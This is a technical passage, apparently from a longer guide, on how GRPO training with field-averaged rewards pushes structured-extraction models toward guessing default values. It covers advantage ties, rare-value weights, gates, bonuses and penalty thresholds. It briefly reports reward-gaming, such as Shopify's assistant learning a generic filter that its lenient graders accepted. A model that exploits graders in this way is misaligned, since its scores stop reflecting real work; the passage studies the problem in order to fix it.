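Sample 1 gets the hard field right but an easy one wrong, so it ties with the two samples that filled in the default. That default, "Not stated", is wrong for this invoice, yet both samples containing it are reinforced, with a combined advantage of +1.15. The two samples that tried to read the number have a combined advantage of −1.15.

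One group like this is due to chance. Over many documents, errors in the other fields should affect readers and guessers about equally, so a record with the correct number earns 0.2 more on average than one without it. That advantage shrinks if looking for the number makes other errors more likely.

Suppose that, later in training, all four samples answer "not stated" for this invoice's purchase-order field and one misreads the total. The rewards are again 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with the same advantages. For the purchase-order field, these add up to zero (3 × 0.58 − 1.73), so there is no net pressure to change the answer. If all four samples get the total right, every reward is 0.8 and every advantage is 0. Each sample still loses 0.2 for the missing purchase-order number, but none contains that number for training to reinforce.

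*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that when all the rewards in a group are identical, loss and accuracy curves can look stable even though the updates no longer have any effect. The problem is even easier to miss with several fields. As long as the total rewards vary within a group, a monitor that counts groups with identical rewards will not flag the purchase-order field.

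The field affects training again as soon as one sample in the group contains the number. If the model produces the number 5% of the time on this invoice, a group of four samples has a 19% chance of including it. At 1%, the chance is 4%, or 15% with sixteen samples.

#### Rare successes and lucky guesses

The advantage formula gives a rare success a lot of weight. If the rewards in a group take only two values, each sample with the higher one gets an advantage of √(number of lower-scoring samples / number of higher-scoring samples). One success among sixteen therefore gets √15 ≈ 3.9, compared with 1 when half the samples succeed. This can help a model recover a field it has almost stopped reading.

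*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lucky guess gets the same weight as an answer the model worked out. The problem is greatest when few answers are possible, as with many extraction fields. Suppose a model reads the currency on 20% of invoices and answers USD on the rest, where USD is right 85% of the time. It gets the currency right on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 88% of invoices, but only 0.20 / 0.88 = 23% of those correct answers come from reading.

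Wang and colleagues tested a replacement formula in which the weight of a correct answer doesn't depend on how many other samples were right. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on math problems. Compared with GRPO, the formula raised average accuracy by 4.5 points on four tests with few possible answers, and by only 0.2 points on four tests with open answers. That pattern fits their explanation. However, they didn't measure guessing directly, and DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the original weighting, did almost as well on the tests with few possible answers (42.8% against 43.1%).

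#### The advantage of being common

Among records that earn the same reward, training tends to favor the one the model already produces most often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a small environment with three equally correct tokens. GRPO converged on one of them even when all three started with the same probability. Random sampling picked one slightly more often, the update made it more likely, and the difference grew. In the invoice group above, "not stated" starts out more likely than the correct number.

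A common record can even hold back one that earns more. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In their simplest setting the outputs share no features, and the logit of each output (the raw score that determines its probability) grows at this rate:

growth = probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the model gives the invoice record with "not stated" 50% of the time, for a reward of 0.8, and the fully correct record 2% of the time, for a reward of 1. The remaining 48% covers many different records that each earn 0.4. The average reward is 0.612. The growth rate is 0.50 × 0.188 = 0.094 for the record with the default and 0.02 × 0.388 = 0.008 for the correct one. The first rate is about twelve times the second, and the correct record at first becomes less likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues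 prove that the resulting delay in learning the best output can be arbitrarily long if that output starts out rare enough.

Extraction may be a milder case. The same analysis shows that a mediocre output doesn't necessarily make the best one harder to learn when the two have similar features, and two records that agree on four out of five fields probably have similar features.

The researchers also ran an experiment that resembles learning one easy field and one hard one. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. In some of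 these cases, however, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. The experiment shows that partial credit can leave the hard part of a task unlearned, although these constraints had no default answer that could earn credit.

#### Giving each field its own advantage

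If calculating one advantage for the whole record causes ties, an obvious response is to calculate a separate one for each field. For tasks with several rewards, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly calculates an advantage for each reward and adds them together. In a group of two, a sample that beats the other on two rewards gets twice the advantage of one that beats it on a single reward, whereas GRPO gives the same advantage in both cases.

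This doesn't break the tie in the invoice group. Sample 1 gains 1.73 as the only one with the correct purchase-order number, but loses 1.73 as the only one with the wrong document type. After adding the advantages for the total field, samples 1, 2 and 3 are again at +0.58. Liu and colleagues also note that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of how the objectives are weighted.

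*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each field's value a separate advantage, so the update would make sample 1's purchase-order number more likely and its document type less likely. The method also uses the model's attention weights to estimate which sentences of the preceding reasoning belong to each field, and gives those sentences that field's advantage.

They tested this on 7,200 product listings with images and text, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the packaged weight, the dimensions and whether the item can be folded. Averaged over three training runs, the relative error fell from 28.4% to 26.1% for weight and from 21.2% to 20.2% for dimensions, and the F1 score for foldability rose from 90.0 to 91.7. On a task of filling in slots from a conversation, the share of completely correct results rose from 75.3% to 81.3%.

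Most of the benefit of separate advantages seems to come from applying them to the reasoning. In a comparison with one training run per method, GRPO had a weight error of 30.9%. Separate advantages reduced the error to 25.3% when applied only to the reasoning, but left it almost unchanged at 30.8% when applied only to the final values. These results suggest that shared advantages harm performance on extraction-like tasks, but they don't show how much of the harm came from default values.

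#### Defaults as an early stage of learning

Models may also learn default values before they learn to read values from the document. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks trained on labeled examples began by giving much the same answer to every input, and that this answer approached the average of the correct ones. The networks learned to distinguish between inputs later. The researchers proved this for simple linear networks with bias terms, which let a network produce an output that doesn't depend on the input. They also observed it in image-recognition networks and found signs of the same pattern in people who practiced a classification task over three days.

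They didn't study language models or reinforcement learning, and their networks went on to learn the task. In supervised training, a wrong answer keeps producing an error signal however often the network repeats it, but in group-relative training, the signal for a field disappears when all the samples agree on it. A default that would be temporary in supervised training could therefore become permanent.

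Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model ignore information it still has. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained small transformers to predict artificial sequences, then tuned them with a reward that depended only on a token's class. Each class contained several tokens, and before tuning, the models' choice among them depended on the preceding sequence. In most of the artificial settings, models tuned without a KL penalty settled on one token per class regardless of the sequence. A simple linear readout could still recover most of the ignored information from the models' activations. The collapse also occurred with exact gradients, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain it.

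Two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, did not collapse in a similar test. Without the penalty, their existing preferences among the tokens became much stronger but still depended on the sequence. In both tests the tokens within a class earned equal rewards, so ignoring the sequence did not reduce the reward. The closest equivalent in extraction is a field where reading adds very little to the reward, such as one whose default is correct 99% of the time. For the purchase-order number, always giving the default loses the field's credit on 40% of invoices, so the model has a much stronger incentive to keep reading.

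### Evidence from tasks close to extraction

In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of default-filling, though with a single label instead of a record. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient would be readmitted, with a reward of 1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one. The true readmission rate was 22%, but after GRPO training without balanced classes, the model predicted readmission in only 6% of cases. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. Training on balanced batches raised macro-F1 to 0.652.

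The model may still have read the summaries despite the 6% figure. If a summary rarely makes readmission more likely than not, "no readmission" has the highest expected reward for nearly every patient. Macro-F1 gives both labels equal importance, unlike the reward, so it can drop even when the model reads the summaries and gives the answers with the highest expected reward.

Zhou and colleagues' results on contracts suggest that imbalance alone isn't enough to cause the problem. The rarest of the three labels in that task made up 11% of examples, yet training without balanced classes gave a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.857 against 0.851). The model was already much better at this task before reinforcement learning, scoring 0.817. This fits the rule of comparing reading accuracy with the base rate, but two datasets can't establish it.

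On a third task, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, Zhou and colleagues found that only 21.9% of groups, each made up of the samples for one document, contained both right and wrong answers at the start of reinforcement learning. The other groups provided no signal.

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes a model that learned to use one field, customer tags, in place of many others. Shopify used GRPO to train Sidekick, an assistant for online merchants, and one of its tasks was to turn a request into a filter on customer data. When a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, the correct filter was `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`, but the model learned to write `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'`.

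The case shows that a model can learn to give a generic answer when the grader accepts answers that merely look plausible. It isn't evidence about field-average credit in particular, because the reward combined syntax and schema checks with ratings from other language models. After Shopify corrected the checks and the model graders, the quality of whole conversations matched that of its supervised baseline.

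No published experiment appears to isolate default-filling in an extraction model tuned on several fields. One could test for it directly by training the same starting model on two versions of the invoice collection, one with 50% of invoices in dollars and the other with 95%, and comparing accuracy on the same set of legible euro invoices. Lower accuracy after training on the second version would indicate that the model had learned a default. But the second version also contains fewer euro invoices to learn from, so the experiment would need a supervised run on each version to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

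## Choosing field weights and balancing the data

If guessing earns too much credit, a developer can give easily guessed fields less weight, give more credit for rare values, change the mix of training documents, or combine the field scores differently. Some of these changes alter the best answer for a document that the model can't read. Others only change which fields training focuses on, and group-relative training cancels some of them.

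### Field weights

Suppose the invoice grader gives the total a weight of 0.5 and each of the other four fields 0.125. The guessing floor drops from 0.66 to 0.125 × (0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.60) = 0.41. The average reward becomes easier to interpret because defaults earn less of it, but the best answer for each field is still the most probable value at any positive weight. A model that can't find the purchase-order number scores highest by answering "not stated", whether the field's weight is 0.125 or 0.9.

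Weights change how much each field influences the update. In a large group of samples where each field is right half the time, independently of the others, a correct value in any field raises a record's advantage by 0.89 under equal weights. Under the new weights, a correct total raises it by 1.79 and a correct value in any other field by 0.45. The purchase-order number loses half its influence along with the easy fields, even though it is the field most at risk of becoming a default. So a weighting chosen only to lower the floor can reduce the training signal for the field where it is most needed.

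A better-chosen weight can give a correct reading a higher reward than a default. In the earlier group of four samples, a record with the right purchase-order number and the wrong document type tied with two records that answered "not stated" for the number and had everything else right. If the purchase-order number is weighted 1/3 and the other fields 1/6 each, the four rewards become 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50. The advantages are then +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the update favors only the record with the correct number. Other combinations will still tie. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that the ordinary formula gives equal advantages to any two outputs with the same weighted sum, regardless of which components they got right.

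Raising a field's weight doesn't help if all the samples agree on that field. Any nonzero weight, however small, keeps a field in training. If four records differ only in tax status, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages at a weight of 0.01 as at 0.5, so the developer has to set the weight to exactly zero to take the field out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this effect in a recommender whose reward was averaged over many people's choices. A list that matched the choice of one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as a list that matched everyone's. One run diverged after about 850 steps, which the paper treats as a worst case. A run on another model, with a control on output length, trained normally.

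Moderate changes in weight may also do little when some fields are much easier than others. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and a much easier one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a math competition, by less than half a percentage point under GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. *EAGER* (2026), on extracting events from text, similarly reports that the reward for correct formatting converged quickly while three other rewards improved gradually.

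#### Subtracting the floor has no effect

Subtracting the guessing floor from the reward, so that a model earns nothing for guessing, does not affect group-relative training. Neither does rescaling the result so that a perfect record earns 1. The advantage formula cancels both changes. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked this on saved groups of responses and found no systematic change in the training coefficients after shifting the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number.

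If the rewards in a group take only two values, the advantages depend only on which samples have the higher one, not on the size of the rewards. *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a benchmark on images of physical fields, uses a "chance-normalized" reward that adjusts for the number of options in a multiple-choice question. Right and wrong answers to the same question still get only two values, so the adjustment can matter only if some samples in the group are invalid or another reward is added. The project also balanced the correct options in its training data, and normalizing rewards within the group doesn't undo that.

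### Weights on rare values

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns that a dataset dominated by one label invites the model to guess that label, and recommends balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. Unlike a field weight, a weight on rare values can change the best answer. If a correct value v earns w(v) instead of 1, the expected reward for answering v is:

expected reward = w(v) × P(v is correct | document)

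Suppose 85% of invoices are in US dollars, 10% in Canadian dollars and 5% in euros. A common choice is to weight each value by the inverse of its base rate. A model that always answers USD then earns 0.85 × (1 / 0.85) = 1 on average. Always answering CAD or EUR also earns 1, so no currency is a better blind guess than the others. A perfect model earns 3, so blind guessing now earns at most a third of the available reward for the currency field, down from 85%.

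The drawback appears on unclear documents. Suppose an invoice has only a "$" sign, and other clues make USD 80% likely and CAD 20% likely. The table compares inverse-frequency weights with a milder formula, log(1 + 1 / base rate).

| Weighting | Expected reward for USD | Expected reward for CAD | CAD is the best answer when its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
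| Logarithmic | 0.62 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Inverse frequency | 0.94 | 2.00 | 11% |

With inverse-frequency weights, the best answer is CAD, which is wrong 80% of the time. These weights favor whichever value has the highest probability relative to its base rate. That may be acceptable if overlooking a Canadian invoice is much worse than mislabeling an American one, but few developers would choose it for a currency field. The logarithmic weights still raise the reward for recognizing Canadian dollars, but USD remains the best answer here.

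#### How normalization cancels the weights

In a task with one field, GRPO's advantage formula cancels these weights. All samples in a group come from the same document, so they share the same correct value and weight. If the weight is 10 and one of four samples correctly answers CAD, the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the advantage is +1.73 for the correct sample and −0.58 for each of the others. Without the weight, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. A weight that multiplies the reward for a whole record cancels in the same way.

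If the weight applies to only one of several fields, normalization removes only part of its effect. Suppose the currency has an inverse-frequency weight, the other four fields have a weight of 1, and each field is right in half the samples. Before normalization, a correct currency adds 8.5 times as much to the reward on a Canadian invoice as on an American one. After normalization, it adds only about 1.9 times as much to the advantage. At that ratio, USD is again the best answer for the ambiguous "$". A developer who reads the grader's code without considering the advantage formula would predict the opposite.

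Penalizing the default can fail for a related reason. *GRPO-RM* (2025), which adapts GRPO to image models, subtracts an extra amount when a pixel is labeled background, because most pixels are background. It calculates a reward for every possible class, so the penalty changes how the classes compare. But in a one-field group where the samples answer only USD or CAD, subtracting 0.3 from every USD answer would leave the advantages unchanged. Subtracting more than 1 would make a wrong CAD outscore a correct USD.

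Developers who control the training code can preserve the weights in several ways. One is to divide all advantages in a batch by the same number, as *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does, because a separate scale for each group would cancel the weight its members share. Another is to skip the division, but this is risky. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a small model learning to call software tools, 0% of the model's outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under GRPO. A third is to normalize the advantages first and then multiply them by the weight.

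Oversampling rare cases avoids the problem because it changes how many groups contain each value without changing the rewards. If the training set includes every Canadian invoice eight times, the updates use eight times as many groups from those invoices. For a one-field task on a hosted service with an unknown advantage formula, oversampling is the more dependable way to follow OpenAI's advice.

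### Experiments with rare classes

The most direct comparison of these methods comes from image recognition. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to identify species of squirrels, damselflies, birds and insect pests from training sets in which some species were much more common than others. It compared three ways of training the model after supervised fine-tuning: plain GRPO, GRPO with an equal chance of sampling each class, and its own method, which multiplies the normalized advantages by a weight. The weight is never below 1 and is larger for classes that are both rare and often misidentified by the starting model.

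The first figure in each cell is for rare species and the second for all species. The pest results are F1 scores and the others are accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | Before GRPO | Plain GRPO | Balanced sampling | TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels | 42.9 / 57.4 | 42.1 / 59.3 | 52.4 / 62.0 | 48.4 / 62.7 |
| Damselflies | 43.5 / 57.0 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 46.4 / 59.0 |
| Birds | 65.8 / 78.2 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 70.7 / 79.9 |
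| Pests | 23.8 / 48.9 | 23.5 / 49.8 | 31.2 / 49.6 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

Plain GRPO slightly lowered the score for rare species on three of the four datasets. On all four, balanced sampling helped rare species most and TARS had the best overall score. In the published examples, the supervised and plain GRPO models mistake rare species for common ones, which resembles default-value guessing.

The overall scores may make rebalancing look better than it would be in use. The published averages imply that rare species made up about 39% of the squirrel test images, although each rare species had fewer than 20 training images and each common one had more than 100. At the original base rates, gains on rare species would count for much less and losses on common ones for more. Accuracy on common squirrels was 88.9% with plain GRPO and 86.7% with balanced sampling.

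Stronger weights weren't always better. Park and colleagues raised their weights to different powers and got the best squirrel results with a power of 0.75, which only partly offsets a class's rarity. Weighting by rarity alone did worse than weighting by both rarity and error rate. For extraction, this suggests giving extra weight to values that the starting model misses rather than to every uncommon value. For example, a euro invoice with "EUR" printed beside the total may not need extra weight.

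Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also got better results with milder weights in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, when 75% of the training prompts came from one subject area, such as math or film reviews. They omitted the division by the standard deviation so that the weights would have an effect. Logarithmic weights gave higher average accuracy than inverse-frequency weights on all three models tested, but the differences were small for two of them (47.8% against 47.3%, and 64.9% against 64.8%). The third model scored 27.9% against 25.6%. The imbalance was between tasks, so there was no single default answer to learn.

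Balancing the documents doesn't necessarily balance the training signal. After unbalanced training, the hospital-readmission model built by Zhou, Chen and colleagues rarely predicted readmission. With equal numbers of documents per label, it swung between overpredicting one label and the other. They found that groups in which all samples earned the same reward were unevenly spread across the labels. They therefore draw extra documents for each label, discard those groups, and keep an equal number of the remaining groups per label. The model then reached its best performance three to five times faster than with balancing alone, though its final macro-F1 on readmissions was only slightly higher, at 0.652 against 0.645.

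For a field in a larger record, the filter would have to use that field's scores. Four sampled invoices may differ in total reward even though they all give the same currency. Oversampling such documents repeats the training signal for the other fields and adds nothing for the currency. The starting model has to produce the rare value at least occasionally, which is one reason to cover rare values well in supervised fine-tuning first. Rebalancing may still be worthwhile in both stages. On damselflies, TARS raised a model's result on rare species from 43.5% to 51.7% after class-balanced supervised training.

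### Balancing the training documents

Balancing has the same effect on unclear documents as inverse-frequency weights. If the training set contains equal numbers of US-dollar, Canadian-dollar and euro invoices, 68% of the invoices with the ambiguous "$" from the earlier example will be Canadian. Training therefore favors answering CAD for these invoices, but that answer is wrong for 80% of these invoices in the original mix.

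The tax-exempt field shows what this can cost overall. In the earlier example, a stamp appears on 60% of exempt invoices and 6% of taxable ones, and 5% of invoices are exempt. A model trained at the original base rates answers "false" every time. A model trained on equal numbers of exempt and taxable invoices answers "true" whenever it sees the stamp, because 91% of the stamped invoices in its training set are exempt. On 1,000 invoices with the original base rates, the two models perform as follows:

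| Training data | Exempt invoices found | Taxable invoices marked exempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base rates | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Balanced | 30 of 50 | 57 | 92.3% |

The balanced model is less accurate but more useful for finding exemptions. It is worth using only if missing an exemption is more than 57/30 = 1.9 times as bad as wrongly reporting one.

Partial balancing is a compromise. Oversampling a rare value by a factor of k changes the best answer only on documents where the common value is less than k times as likely. For an ambiguous "$", USD is four times as likely as CAD, so a developer could include each Canadian invoice three times without changing the best answer. Full balancing would require a factor of 8.5, which would change it to CAD. Balancing doesn't affect a model that can read a clearly printed currency, because the printed value is by far the most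 probable either way.

A record with several fields is harder to balance, because every extra copy of an invoice changes the base rates of all its fields. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), on structured extraction from patients' messages, weights each training example by the rarest code it contains. (It trains on preferences between outputs, so GRPO's cancellation doesn't apply.) With invoices, this approach could give a document a large weight because of its unusual currency, which would also give more weight to its very common tax status. If most of the Canadian invoices come from two suppliers, oversampling them also gives the model more chances to learn those suppliers' usual values.

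#### Changing the documents or the question

A more targeted method is to edit documents so that only the value in question changes. Lin and colleagues did this with high-resolution photos. One photo shows a woman holding up a smartphone, and edited versions replace it with a calculator or a TV remote. Because the question stays the same, a model that always answers "smartphone" is right about one version and wrong about the other two.

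They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 of these sets and 2,000 single images. Ordinary GRPO, applied separately to each version, raised the share of test sets with all three answers right from 34.6% to 59.3% at the highest resolution. Another method, which gives a correct answer more weight when the model also gets the other versions right, reached 63.3% but did worse than GRPO at the lowest resolution (38.7% against 44.0%). Because the training included other images, the improvement over the untrained model can't be credited to the edited photos alone.

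A developer could copy invoices that clearly state "USD" and change the currency to "EUR" or "CAD" in both the copies and their reference records. This gives the model practice in reading currencies without adding many ambiguous Canadian invoices to the training set. The base rates among unclear invoices can stay the same, so there is less reason to expect the model to choose the wrong currency for them. The edits should also cover related details, such as bank information and tax numbers, or the model may learn to recognize edited invoices by their contradictions.

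Splitting a broad class, as OpenAI suggests for limiting lucky guesses, can lower the floor. Suppose "invoice" is the correct document type 90% of the time and could be split into invoices for goods (50%) and for services (40%). The floor would drop from 0.90 to 0.50 for that field and from 0.66 to 0.58 for the record. The split is useful only if the documents show the difference and annotators can label it consistently. If users later merge the two classes, some of the training will have gone into a distinction nobody needs.

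OpenAI also suggests open-ended answers, which for extraction could mean asking the model to quote the words that support each value. The grader can then withhold credit for "USD" unless the quoted words occur in the document. This makes blind guessing harder, but a model can still quote an ambiguous "$" and guess the currency. The grader also needs a special rule for "not stated", because there are no words to quote.

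### Products, gates and bonuses

Averaging is only one way to combine field scores. A product or a minimum gives no credit if any field is wrong. A gate gives no credit unless one required field is right. A bonus adds credit for a completely correct record. OpenAI's multigrader formulas can express all of these. For example, `total * (currency + type + tax + po + total) / 5` is a gate on the total.

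The table shows the guessing floor for the invoice collection and the share of groups in which every record earns zero. As before, the second calculation assumes four samples and a model that gets each field right 60% of the time. Both calculations treat the fields as independent.

| Rule | Guessing floor | Groups with only zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Field average | 0.66 | About 0% |
| Product or minimum | About 0 | 72% |
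| Field average, but 0 if the total is wrong | About 0 | 3% |
| Field average, but 0 if the purchase-order number is wrong | 0.44 | 3% |
| Half field average, half bonus for a perfect record | 0.33 | About 0% |

A gate on the total still rewards default guessing, as the field average did. It has almost no floor and few groups of zeros, but a low floor only limits what a model can score without reading anything. Once the model has read the total, it can fill in defaults elsewhere. With the reading accuracies from the previous section, reading every field scores 0.595 under this gate, while using defaults for document type, tax status and purchase-order number and reading the rest scores 0.612.

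If the fields are independent given the document, the most probable value remains a best answer for each field under every rule in the table, because making one field more likely to be right never lowers the expected reward. The rules differ in how much a wrong field reduces the reward, and so in how strongly training responds to it.

#### Products and minimums

With exact matching, taking the product or the minimum of the field scores is equivalent to exact-record scoring. The two differ if the grader gives partial credit. For example, five field scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.9. Both protect much less against guessing if the hard field is scored leniently. In the earlier example with closely spaced totals, a constant guess averages 0.88, and the floor rises from about 0 to 0.38.

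*SEVA* (2026) illustrates the risk of too little signal. The project trained a model to check whether sources support a claim and return its findings in a structured format. After 350 steps with an all-or-nothing reward, the F1 score was no better than the 64.9 reached by supervised fine-tuning, and the share of outputs with the right format was still only about 72%. A graded reward raised these figures to 69.0 and 100%. It also gave credit for different things than the all-or-nothing reward did, so the gain may not come only from having fewer groups in which every output scored zero.

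A softer product reduces credit without removing it. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a paper on reading Thai documents, multiplies the main reward by a factor that starts at 1, loses 0.1 for each kind of structural error, and never falls below 0.6. If the invoice grader applied the same penalty for each wrong field, the floor would drop only from 0.66 to 0.56. The penalty is a sensible way to discourage malformed output, but it does little to discourage guessing defaults.

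#### Gates

Gating, or giving credit for an easy goal only when a harder one is met, can help when a model learns the easy goal at the expense of the harder one. In the math experiment with the length reward, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding a short answer only if it was correct. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own method, GDPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. Accuracy with GRPO fell slightly on three of the other four tests.

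*TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a model that explores an unfamiliar database, lists the tables and columns it needs, and then writes a query. When the researchers rewarded a correct list regardless of the final result, 52.7% of queries returned the right answer, compared with 64.5% when they rewarded it only if the query also worked. The model spent more turns exploring the database when the reward didn't depend on the query.

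For an invoice grader, a similar rule would give credit for the currency, document type and tax status only if the purchase-order number is right. A wrong "not stated" would then lose the credit for all four fields. But if the model already answers "not stated" 95% of the time on an invoice with a printed number, all four samples will earn zero in 81% of groups, and the model will learn nothing from those groups, even about the other fields. A gate is more useful on a field that the model still reads fairly often.

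#### A bonus for a perfect record

Adding a bonus to the field average avoids most groups in which every reward is zero. For sets of related photos, Lin and colleagues add a reward for solving the whole set to the ordinary reward for each correct answer, because the whole-set reward gives almost no signal while the model still fails on one photo in the set.

A bonus for getting the whole record right also discourages contradictory records. In the earlier example of an invoice with a missing address, field-average credit favored Canada as the country and US dollars as the currency, a combination that never occurred. If half the reward depends on the whole record being right, that combination earns 0.25, while Canada with Canadian dollars earns 0.40, the most of any record.

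The bonus for a perfect record becomes less useful as the number of fields grows. A model that gets each of 20 fields right 90% of the time produces a perfect record only 12% of the time. Lin and colleagues deal with a similar problem in larger sets by rewarding correct groups of three instead of the complete set. An extraction grader could similarly reward correct groups of related fields, such as country and currency, or the quantity, unit price and amount on an invoice line.

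### Separate advantages for parts of the output

Separate advantages improved extraction in the AnchorCredit experiments, and they can also follow the stages of a task. Jian and colleagues divided the query-writing task at the point where the model lists its tables and columns. One advantage, based on that list, applies only to the text up to that point. Another, based on the final query and the format, applies to the entire output. The training loss adds the two, with a weight of 0.25 on the list part.

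| Training signal | Queries with the right result |
|---|---|
| Final query only | 60.9% |
| Reward for the list added to the same score | 58.7% |
| Separate advantages, weight 0.125 | 64.0% |
| Separate advantages, weight 0.25 | 64.5% |
| Separate advantages, weight 0.375 | 54.2% |

Adding the intermediate reward to the overall score made the model worse, while applying it separately helped. But the result depended heavily on the weight. At 0.375, the model kept exploring the database at the expense of writing the query. An extraction model's reward could be divided similarly between finding the relevant passages and filling in the fields, if the developer has labels for the passages.

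Computing a separate advantage for each field makes it easier for training to find and reinforce a correct reading, because an error in another field no longer has to count against it. The model still has an incentive to give defaults, though. If it can't read a purchase-order number, "not stated" remains the answer most likely to be right.

Normalizing each field's reward separately also changes where weights must go. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that this normalization removes any shift or positive rescaling of a reward. A field weight inside the grader would therefore have no effect. The inverse-frequency weights on a field's values would also disappear, because each field now behaves like a one-field task. The developer has to apply both kinds of weight to the advantages after normalization, where Liu and colleagues apply theirs.

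OpenAI's hosted service can't calculate several advantages and assign them to different tokens through its graders, because a multigrader returns only one combined score. Microsoft's similar system has the same limitation if it trains only on the result of the combining formula. Customers can do this on a service that lets them write the training loop and the loss, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker. On the other services, developers can still choose the field weights, the combination rule and the training documents.

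## Setting the penalty for wrong values

Subtracting points for wrong values is a common way to discourage guessing, but it works only if the model can leave a field blank and a blank scores higher than a wrong value. If the model has to fill every field, the penalty doesn't change which value is best.

### When a penalty changes nothing

Suppose the invoice grader gives 1 for a correct value and subtracts a penalty λ for a wrong one. A value that is right with probability p then has this expected score:

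p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

The average score increases with p, the probability that a value is correct, whatever the penalty, so the most probable value remains the best answer. Suppose an invoice shows no currency, and USD has an 85% chance of being correct and EUR 15%. At a penalty of λ = 10, guessing the default, USD, earns −0.65 on average, while guessing EUR earns −8.35.

Giving every field the same penalty has no effect on group-relative training. The penalty multiplies each record's reward by 1 + λ and subtracts a constant, and the advantage formula cancels both changes.

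Different penalties for different fields act as field weights. A field with weight w and penalty λ has as much influence as an unpenalized field with weight w(1 + λ). For example, giving the purchase-order number a penalty of 1 and the other fields none produces the same advantages as weighting it 1/3 and each of the others 1/6.

A penalty that depends on which value the model gives can change the best answer. If only a wrong "USD" loses a point and the alternative is EUR, USD is the better answer only when its probability is above two thirds. This shifts errors from one currency to the other, but the model still guesses.

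A grader can also accidentally encourage the model to claim that a stated value is missing. If the grader subtracts 1 for a wrong purchase-order number but gives 0 for a false "not stated", then "not stated" scores better on average than any reading with less than a 50% chance of being right, even on an invoice that clearly has a number.

### The answer threshold

Now suppose the model can abstain and earn a score of a. Giving a value is better when p − λ(1 − p) > a, which rearranges to:

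p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. The field's weight cancels out because it multiplies all three scores. If abstaining earns 0, the threshold is λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

The formula accounts for the multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues described earlier. Their scoring corresponds to λ = 1.5, so the threshold was 60% when abstaining earned 0 points and 0% when abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer.

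#### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the equivalent rule for classifiers in 1970. An error has a loss of 1, and declining to classify has a loss of c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier with any number of classes should decline when its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1 / (1 + λ) gives the threshold for a grader that scores abstention as 0.

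*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier doesn't need exact probabilities to follow this rule. At c = 0.2, it only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%. This suits reinforcement learning, which rewards the decision and doesn't require a probability.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is more pessimistic. It says that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and that these are impossible to obtain in practice. The two positions are compatible, since an estimation error does harm only if it moves a case across the threshold. But errors that do so can lower the score substantially. With c = 0.2, or λ = 4, a model that answers when it has only a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

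#### Corrections for guessing in exams

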